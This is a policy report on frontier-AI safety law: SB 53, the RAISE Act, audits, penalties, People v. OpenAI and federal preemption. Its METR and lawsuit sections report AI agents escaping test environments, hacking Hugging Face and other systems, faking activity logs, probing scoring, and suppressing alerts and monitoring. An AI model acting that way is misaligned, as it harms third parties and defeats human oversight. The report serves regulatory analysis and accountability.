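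No outside body is known to have checked either account. The researchers' account is more detailed, but an employer may have legal reasons not to discuss individual staff. Wang's case seems to have had little to do with METR.

SB 53 would probably not protect a disclosure to METR. METR is a private nonprofit, not the attorney general or a federal authority, and nobody there has authority over an OpenAI employee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were justified.

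Korbak's case differs from an ordinary leak because OpenAI had brought METR in. He needed no whistleblower rights as long as he followed his instructions, since that work was authorized, and SB 53 gave him no right to go beyond them. An employee in his position therefore depends on the company's view of what he may say, which is a poor arrangement when the evaluator is investigating that company.

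If one of the researchers had told a superior about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, that disclosure might be protected, and a court would then ask whether it had contributed to the dismissal. The letter says that Balesni coordinated with board members and executives, but the published accounts don't show that he reported such a danger or violation. All three had also posted on X in September about safety concerns or slowing frontier development, but SB 53 doesn't protect public statements.

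A law that protected disclosures to every private group would protect an employee who gave trade secrets, or details that would help someone steal a model, to any organization that called itself a safety group. Legislators could avoid this risk by protecting only communications about safety with an evaluator that the company had hired or the state had approved. They could also protect the evaluators, who have no protection under SB 53 if they report what they find to the state.

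### Annual audits in Illinois

An audit doesn't depend on an employee being willing to risk their job. The California Report recommended outside assessment, and early versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required it, but neither final law does. CSIS reports that the requirement in New York's bill met fierce opposition.

California dropped a clause that would have required large developers, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they had substantially complied with their safety protocols. The auditor would have written a report listing any substantial failures and, within 30 days of finishing, sent the attorney general a high-level summary. The summary would have been exempt from public records requests.

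Illinois kept a requirement of this kind in SB 315, which makes large frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS calls this a "hard obligation" and notes that a Michigan bill with a similar requirement is not close to passing. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

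An audit would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders couldn't tell which document was OpenAI's binding framework in February or exactly how the company had monitored the model internally. An auditor with access to internal records could have identified the framework quickly and tested OpenAI's account of the monitoring. The attorney general would then have had evidence from someone other than OpenAI or its critics.

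An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can find only failures to follow it. If the framework calls for "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor must either accept the company's idea of what is appropriate or substitute another. An evaluator tests the model itself, and might find that it can plan a cyberattack even though the company followed every step of its framework. An auditor, on the other hand, might find that the company skipped a required review of a harmless model. A state that wanted to know about both kinds of problem would need both audits and model evaluations.

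Auditors paid by the companies they audit also have a reason to be lenient. There are so few large frontier developers that losing one client could cost an auditor much of its income. Yearly audits are slow too, since a company can release several models between them.

### SB 813: voluntary verification in California

In 2026 California passed a less strict law on outside assessment, State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 (Chapter 179 of that year's statutes). Newsom approved it on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

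SB 813, another California law, sets up a system for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. According to a California State Senate press release, the state's Government Operations Agency will direct the system, and the organizations must show that they have suitable expertise. The release describes the framework as voluntary, so SB 813 doesn't restore the audits that legislators took out of SB 53.

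Newsom signed a related bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Together, the two laws could help with the problem of lenient auditors, since any registered auditor a company chose would be subject to state standards.

Because the system is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part. The system may still have some effect, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. Customers and journalists could then ask why a company had not used a state-recognized evaluator. The new organizations could also give California a starting point if it later makes audits compulsory. In the November 2026 report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues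 concluded that the state still needed to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

### What METR found at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's work shows how much an outsider can learn in a short time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, six days of access. According to Nolan, critics thought both the time and the access were too limited. METR still worked out how many agents had taken part and found the faked activity logs, which are the best evidence that the incident may have been reportable as deception.

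OpenAI initially said the models had gone looking for the answers to their test, but METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This difference matters for prevention because better protection of answer keys would not stop a model from breaking into other systems to study the scoring.

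METR's second case concerned Anthropic and how fast AI was improving its own successors. Faster progress can leave less time to test each model and prepare for new dangers. Anthropic published a risk report covering the subject in August 2026, and METR concluded in a November review that the report had understated the acceleration.

After seeing internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It said this was "based on what we expect from future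 models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing doesn't show that METR's work changed the company's mind, but investors and officials now had an outside estimate to compare with Anthropic's.

They could not check that estimate very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible and the risk is real, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most important evidence, much as it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

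METR's conclusion does not establish a violation of SB 53's ban on misleading statements. A company can honestly and reasonably underestimate its own rate of progress, and faster research is not in itself one of the act's catastrophic risks.

Both reviews depended on the company's consent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't give METR a right to enter a laboratory, see particular records or publish what it finds. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also hesitate to embarrass the company, although METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that evaluators don't always hold back. Anthropic and OpenAI may grant more access, though either could still change its mind. Anthropic said in September that it would let outside evaluators verify its safety practices, and OpenAI has told its staff that it agrees with the dismissed researchers' request to place outside auditors inside the company.

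Outsiders can sometimes find an incident without access to a company's systems. Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, and the company had reportedly known about the hijacking for months. That attack left traces on someone else's website, but a model that deceived its developer inside a private network would leave none that outsiders could see.

A state could reduce the problem of redaction by requiring companies to show officials the full text of outside reviews. Officials could then check whether the redactions were necessary without revealing the evidence to competitors, though they would need enough technical knowledge to understand it. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted text for five years, but only for documents they publish to comply with the act, so the requirement doesn't cover METR's reports.

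## Who enforces the laws and with what penalties

In both California and New York, the state must prove a breach in court before it can collect a large penalty, and only the attorney general can bring the case. New York's DIGIT can also impose small daily fines.

Neither attorney general is publicly known to have used these powers. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on 16 November 2026, it relied on much older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

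### From suspicion to penalty in California

SB 53 allows a civil penalty for four kinds of breach by a large frontier developer. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which reproduces the clause, lists them:

- failing to publish a compliant document, or to send one to the state, when the act requires it;
- making a false or misleading statement that the act forbids;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
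- failing to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The document must be "compliant", so a company could face a penalty for leaving one of the ten required subjects out of its framework, just as it could for publishing no framework.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and the developer then releases a model without the test. A case would go through these steps:

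1. An employee reports the missing test, or someone outside the company notices it. Cal OES may pass on what it knows but can't impose a penalty.
2. The attorney general investigates, if necessary with a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over documents or testify.
3. The attorney general sues. Nobody else can seek this penalty, including Cal OES, a local prosecutor, a competitor or a person whom the model has harmed.
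4. A court decides whether the developer broke its framework and sets a penalty that depends on how severe the violation was, up to $1 million.

If the transparency report falsely stated that the experts had tested the model, the false statement could be a separate violation and raise the maximum penalty to $2 million. The clause doesn't explain how to count violations. If the untested model stayed on the market for 30 days, the attorney general might argue for 30 violations and the developer for one.

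Employees who suffer retaliation can still bring their own suits under SB 53, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025).

Discovering a breach may be the hardest step. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi describes SB 53 more favorably, as one of the "trust but verify" laws that empower government bodies to check companies' claims.

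The criticism fits the text of SB 53 better, because the act provides for no inspections or audits and gives Cal OES no power to demand answers. It also fits the events of 2026, when a watchdog group started the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by comparing documents OpenAI had published, and the public first heard of the July break-in from its victim, Hugging Face.

### Registration and fines in New York

New York will know better which companies it is regulating, because large frontier developers must register with DIGIT. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that companies have until 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect, to register. California has no such register, so its attorney general may have to work out which companies have passed the compute threshold, often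 from figures that only the companies have.

Registration won't reveal every covered company, because a developer that believes its models are below the threshold won't register. DIGIT would need some other reason to question that developer's figures.

DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or failing to correct false information in it. DIGIT must first give notice and hold a hearing, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer that failed to comply for a year would owe $365,000. EconoTimes reports that DIGIT can also penalize some violations of the rules on assessments, the charges large developers pay toward the cost of oversight.

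These assessments could cost a company more than a fine would. If the program cost $6 million a year and DIGIT split that equally among six developers, each would pay $1 million every year, as much as the largest penalty for a first violation. The assessments would also give DIGIT money for technical staff even if it found no violations.

DIGIT's rulemaking power is broader than its enforcement power, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Department of Financial Services, to which DIGIT belongs, as having "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". DIGIT's rules may require companies to provide further information after a critical safety incident. For example, it could make a developer explain how its agents got out of a test environment and what the developer had changed since. Cal OES can't require this. DIGIT's own fines are small and cover only registration and payment, so New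 York depends on its attorney general for anything more serious.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Ten violations could cost a company up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. New York's list of violations is close to California's but adds a missing disclosure statement. The RAISE Act states that it gives private parties no right to sue.

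On 17 November James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. EconoTimes reports that the unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and propose policy. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it. The unit was still hiring six weeks before the act was due to take effect. Besides lawyers, it will need people who can read model evaluations and computing records, because evidence that a company breached its own framework may appear only in technical documents.

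The table compares the consequences of several kinds of conduct under the two acts.

| Conduct | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A large frontier developer breaks its framework, omits a required document or incident report, or makes a forbidden statement | Up to $1 million per violation, after a suit by the attorney general | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, after a suit by the attorney general |
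| A large frontier developer files no disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day from DIGIT after a hearing; the attorney general can also sue |
| A smaller frontier developer fails to report a critical safety incident | No civil penalty | No civil penalty from the attorney general |
| A large frontier developer meets all its disclosure duties, follows its framework and releases a dangerous model | No civil penalty | No civil penalty |

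### What neither state can order

Neither act lets officials stop a training run, delay a release or withdraw a model because it is dangerous. New York's requirement to file a disclosure statement doesn't change this, because a company can meet it whatever its models can do.

According to the findings in the New York State Senate bill, collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the penalties don't directly enforce such care.

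Suppose California's attorney general learns that a company is about to release a model that can help amateurs make a nerve agent. If the company's framework permits the release, SB 53 provides no penalty. If the framework forbids it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but only after the company has violated the framework. The penalty clause doesn't mention court orders to prevent a release, so the attorney general would have to seek one under another law.

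### How large the penalties are

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about 17 hours of sales, for a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer, with $500 million a year. The share is far smaller for the leading developers. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualized revenue for 2025 above $20 billion. Alphabet, whose revenue counts toward Google DeepMind's total, took in about $400 billion that year. If their revenue has grown in 2026, the shares below are too high.

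By comparison, the European Union's AI Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share | $3 million as a share | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the threshold in both state laws | 0.2% | 0.6% | €15 million |
| $20 billion, OpenAI | 0.005% | 0.015% | $600 million |
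| $400 billion, Alphabet | 0.00025% | 0.00075% | $12 billion |

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Alphabet takes in about every 80 seconds. The state would have to prove 12,000 violations, each carrying the maximum penalty, to match the largest fine Alphabet could face in Europe.

These are all maximums, and real fines may be much lower. Europe's maximum rises with a company's revenue, while each state's maximum is the same for a company with $500 million in revenue as for one with $400 billion.

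Paying a fixed maximum penalty can also cost a company less than obeying the law. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day. If a promised safety test would delay a new model by one day, and that model would bring in 2 percent of the company's revenue, the delay would cost about $1.1 million. A company that considered only the money would skip the test even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for a single violation.

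Besides leading to a penalty, a lawsuit can expose a company's internal documents, and a court's finding that the company lied about safety could put off customers, investors and recruits. These consequences may well deter a developer more than the penalty does, but they depend on somebody discovering the breach and the attorney general deciding to sue.

### SB 53's enforcement record

As of early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no lawsuit or penalty under it is publicly known. Probably no company has paid a penalty, because the attorney general must seek one in court and court filings are normally public. Investigations are harder to rule out because they can stay confidential. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation.

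The California Attorney General's office wrote in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly while it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Those laws could include SB 53, though the office did not announce a case under it.

Eleven months is also a short time to enforce a new law. Companies had to publish their first frameworks, and the attorney general would need evidence of what they did afterward. Public information doesn't show whether the lack of penalties means that companies complied, that their promises were too vague to break, or that nobody outside the companies noticed the breaches.

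### People v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November, he filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the organization's nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, its business. The suit also leaves room for up to 100 defendants the state has not yet named.

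In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The complaint says OpenAI protects the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes those protections during training and experiments. The state therefore calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known types of weaknesses and too little oversight.

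The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. OpenAI has told the state that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. Bonta's office treats this late discovery as evidence of poor monitoring, and if the court agrees, it would support the state's case rather than excuse the company.

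OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The complaint alleges that these assurances were misleading, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept running tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

Bonta's office alleges that the July attack was one of many, and that OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained unauthorized access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. It also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports another of the complaint's allegations, that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, although it had told the public about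 only 27 such cases.

Those incidents were not necessarily reportable under SB 53. The act counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the state's figure includes any loss of control during a test. It is also unclear how serious most were. Still, the figure shows how many incidents an investigation can uncover that the reporting rules may not cover.

Another allegation is closer to SB 53's definition. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta says OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles the act's deception category, which doesn't require an injury, but the news report doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the agents met the category's other conditions.

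#### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the office as saying that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages described only some incidents, and only in general terms. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

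OpenAI disagrees. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office to share information and would continue to do so. The two accounts don't fully conflict, since OpenAI did give investigators the number of incidents, and a company can cooperate on some requests while resisting others. A judge could settle the dispute by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

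The dispute shows how little SB 53 helps an investigator. Its penalty clause doesn't mention refusing a subpoena, so the attorney general has to rely on general powers and, if necessary, ask a court to enforce them. New York could make investigations easier if DIGIT used its rulemaking power to require a standard account of each critical safety incident.

#### What the state wants

The state is asking for

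- orders to stop the alleged unlawful practices;
- an order to abate, or end, the alleged public nuisance;
- $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law;
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly;
- any profits from the alleged violations.

The penalty for each violation is one four-hundredth of SB 53's maximum, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 lost-control incidents and held both defendants liable, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one for each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, again holding both liable, they would total about $3.5 million. If it counted each time a misleading statement reached a customer, the total could be far higher. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties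 over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, under this law and a related one on false advertising. The penalty was $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations.

The orders could matter more to OpenAI than the money. A court might require it to isolate its tests from the internet or monitor them continuously, which would directly affect how it develops models. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets rules like that.

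#### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

According to Boone, Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had earlier announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

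The allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards depends on what the company said and what it knew. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, which might persuade a judge that the problem is technically hard but doesn't answer that allegation.

The improvements are more relevant to the public nuisance claim. California's nuisance law concerns interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Typical cases involve a continuing condition such as pollution, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and hit one company. The state answers that OpenAI is still developing and testing powerful models, so anyone with a computer connected to the internet remains at risk. OpenAI could respond that its new safeguards have ended any danger. The court would then have to examine how well the company now contains its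 tests.

As of 5 December 2026, the case was less than three weeks old and had no known ruling, trial date or settlement. The claims in the complaint remain allegations.

At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. Those cases concern people who use a released product, while California's case is about the testing of models inside the company.

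### Why California used older laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention the act, and neither do the news reports by the Associated Press, Xinhua, CyberScoop and CalMatters. According to the CalMatters report, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), the legal theory is that OpenAI's failure to rein in the agents put the public at risk and violated the Unfair Competition Law.

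SB 53 could still play a role in the suit. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a practice can be unlawful because it breaks another statute. A count in the complaint could therefore base an unfair competition claim on a violation of SB 53 without naming the act in the caption. Public accounts of the suit don't describe such a count. A claim for SB 53's own $1 million penalties would normally appear among the remedies, but that list contains only the $2,500 penalties.

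One reason to use older law is that SB 53 may not cover the attack. Cal OES said in August that the attack did not meet the threshold for an incident report. If Bonta had sued OpenAI for failing to report it, the company could have quoted the state's own official in its defense.

The act also doesn't require safe testing. To win under SB 53, the attorney general would have to identify a specific promise in OpenAI's binding framework and prove that OpenAI broke it. The complaint alleges that the company violated its internal policies, but those policies aren't necessarily part of the framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that running dangerous tests without enough oversight was unfair whether or not OpenAI had promised anything.

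The state can also challenge misleading statements more easily under the older Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, and it excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law covers any statement likely to deceive the public, whatever its subject, and the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. It can also cover assurances made before 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and the state's case draws on years of them.

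Finally, the older laws allow the court orders that the state wants, while SB 53's penalty clause allows only monetary penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The choice is therefore good evidence that SB 53 is a weak tool against unsafe conduct inside a laboratory, though we can infer little from it about how well the act works as a disclosure law. California's attorneys general have long used the Unfair Competition Law against businesses, often because it is so broad, and would probably have considered it here even if SB 53 had been much stronger. Bonta may also lack the documents to prove that OpenAI breached its framework, given his complaint about the subpoenas. If the court makes OpenAI hand over more, he could later ask to add a claim under SB 53.

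SB 53 may help the state bring cases under the Unfair Competition Law, even when SB 53's own penalties would be hard to win. It requires companies to publish information about their safeguards, which gives prosecutors more statements to compare with what the companies did.

General law doesn't specify in advance how well a developer must isolate a test or how quickly it must notice an escape, so a company may learn the standard only when a judge applies it after something has gone wrong. A court order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta, although their lawyers would certainly read it. If the parties settle, other developers may never get a ruling on what the law requires of them.

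## Federal policy and the attempts to override state law

Congress has passed no law requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident. The federal government at first left the subject to the states, but by December 2026 it had set up voluntary reviews of new models, obtained written safety promises from six companies and begun investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

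President Trump and some members of Congress have been trying since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. So far they haven't blocked any part of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### What Washington asks of frontier developers

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the order's 1 August deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish the framework. Companies that officials had not briefed might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in September, a coalition asked Trump to release the framework.

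On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House has since listed xAI as SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

The accord calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

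- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This provision covers the Hugging Face attack and doesn't require an injury or $1 billion in damage. The accord also includes the outside audits that lawmakers removed from both state bills. On paper, its terms are more demanding than those of either state law.

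The pact creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The pact's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

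The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house group to check model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safeguards |
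| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to review compliance |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, much as it writes its own framework under SB 53.

The companies agreed on the dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October the task force told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't fine a company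 that hides an incident, though it can put political pressure on one.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the legal power to enforce a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, similar to the California law behind *People v. OpenAI*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency began a probe in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that each demand ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

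On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The company also expects to face more government scrutiny than its competitors, and Curi thought the FTC's focus appeared to support this. The evidence is mixed, since OpenAI also received a subpoena and the agency said it would send demands to more organizations.

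The table compares the accord and the probe with the state laws.

| | SB 53 and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act | White House accord | FTC probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding or voluntary | Binding on every developer above the thresholds | Voluntary; six companies signed | Companies must answer the demands, but the probe sets no safety rules |
| Public or private | Public frameworks and transparency reports; confidential incident reports | Public commitments; auditors report to the company's board | Mostly private unless the FTC brings a case or settles |
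| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | None | Usually no fine for a first violation; more than $50,000 for each breach of a later FTC order |
| Ease of withdrawal | A company can weaken its framework but can't leave; ending the duties takes a new state or federal law, or a court ruling | A company can leave at any time | A company can't leave, but the FTC can close the probe |

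The accord may be a little harder to ignore than the table suggests. If a company told customers that outside auditors had approved its controls when they hadn't, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might also apply. Neither would stop a company from openly withdrawing from the accord.

The accord also covers only the companies that chose to sign it, and Microsoft and Amazon, which have both published safety policies, did not. A state law applies to any company that meets its thresholds, whether or not the company agrees with it.

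### How preemption works

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also pass a law that bars states from regulating a subject, without setting a federal rule of its own. Federal agencies can override state law too, but only with powers Congress has given them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order.

States can also override local law. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco couldn't pass its own version of the law for OpenAI.

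A federal law can set a floor, a minimum that states may add to, or a ceiling that stops them from requiring more. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can require higher pay, and many do.

If Congress gave developers seven days, the period in Representative Moran's bill, to report the incidents that SB 53 and the RAISE Act now cover, the result would depend on the kind of preemption.

| Federal approach | Deadline in California, now 15 days | Deadline in New York, now 72 hours | Could a state add thefts of model weights that injure nobody? |
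|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day floor | 7 days | 72 hours | Yes |
| Seven-day ceiling | 7 days | 7 days | No |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | None | None | No |

Either a federal floor or a federal ceiling would shorten California's deadline, but only a ceiling would remove New York's faster one. Under a moratorium, neither state could enforce its law.

### The moratorium of 2025

The first major attempt was a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, which would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems. Republican senators then proposed a version tied to federal broadband money. The RAISE Act passed New York's legislature in June, while SB 53 was still a bill, and the House text would have made both unenforceable until 2035.

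The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The margin overstates Senate support for state AI regulation. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort in the Senate, voted to remove the moratorium after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, fell apart. House Republicans tried again late in the year but failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill.

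States kept passing AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted them by mid-2026. It suggested that federal threats may have reduced the number of states passing such laws, even if they hadn't dramatically reduced the number of laws.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal agencies to act against state AI laws until Congress passed one. The order couldn't cancel those laws itself, so it relied on lawsuits, funding conditions and agencies' existing powers.

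| Step in the order | Due | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Not published by June |
| A notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March | Not published by June |
| An FTC statement on state laws that make models alter truthful answers | 11 March | Not issued by late April |
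| A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not yet due in June, because there was no list |
| A proposal for federal legislation | No date | A White House framework that would preempt state AI laws |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that agencies had missed all three March deadlines. In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that only the Justice Department had been on time. The White House's legislative proposal would not create a new regulatory body, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) in AGORA's database of AI policies.

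Much of the rest of the order was delayed because the Commerce list was missing. Without it, there were no states to list in the broadband notice, and the FCC's 90-day period didn't begin. The FCC step was probably the order's most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because it concerned a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The other agencies mainly targeted laws that affect a model's outputs, which neither act regulates.

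The funding threat was also limited. The federal broadband program had originally set aside about $1.86 billion for California and $665 million for New York, but the order put at risk only the program's "non-deployment funds", the money left over after paying to build networks, and only as far as federal law allowed. The order also told agencies to consider denying other grants to states unless they agreed not to enforce their AI laws.

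In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over the state's AI discrimination law. The order had objected that this law might force models to give false answers. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this appears to be the first federal attempt to have a state AI law struck down since the order.

### Whether anyone has named or challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act

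The executive order singles out only Colorado's law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes, and doesn't name SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But it does tell the Commerce Department to look for laws that force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A critic could argue that either act does this, though a court would have to decide whether the disclosures are unconstitutional.

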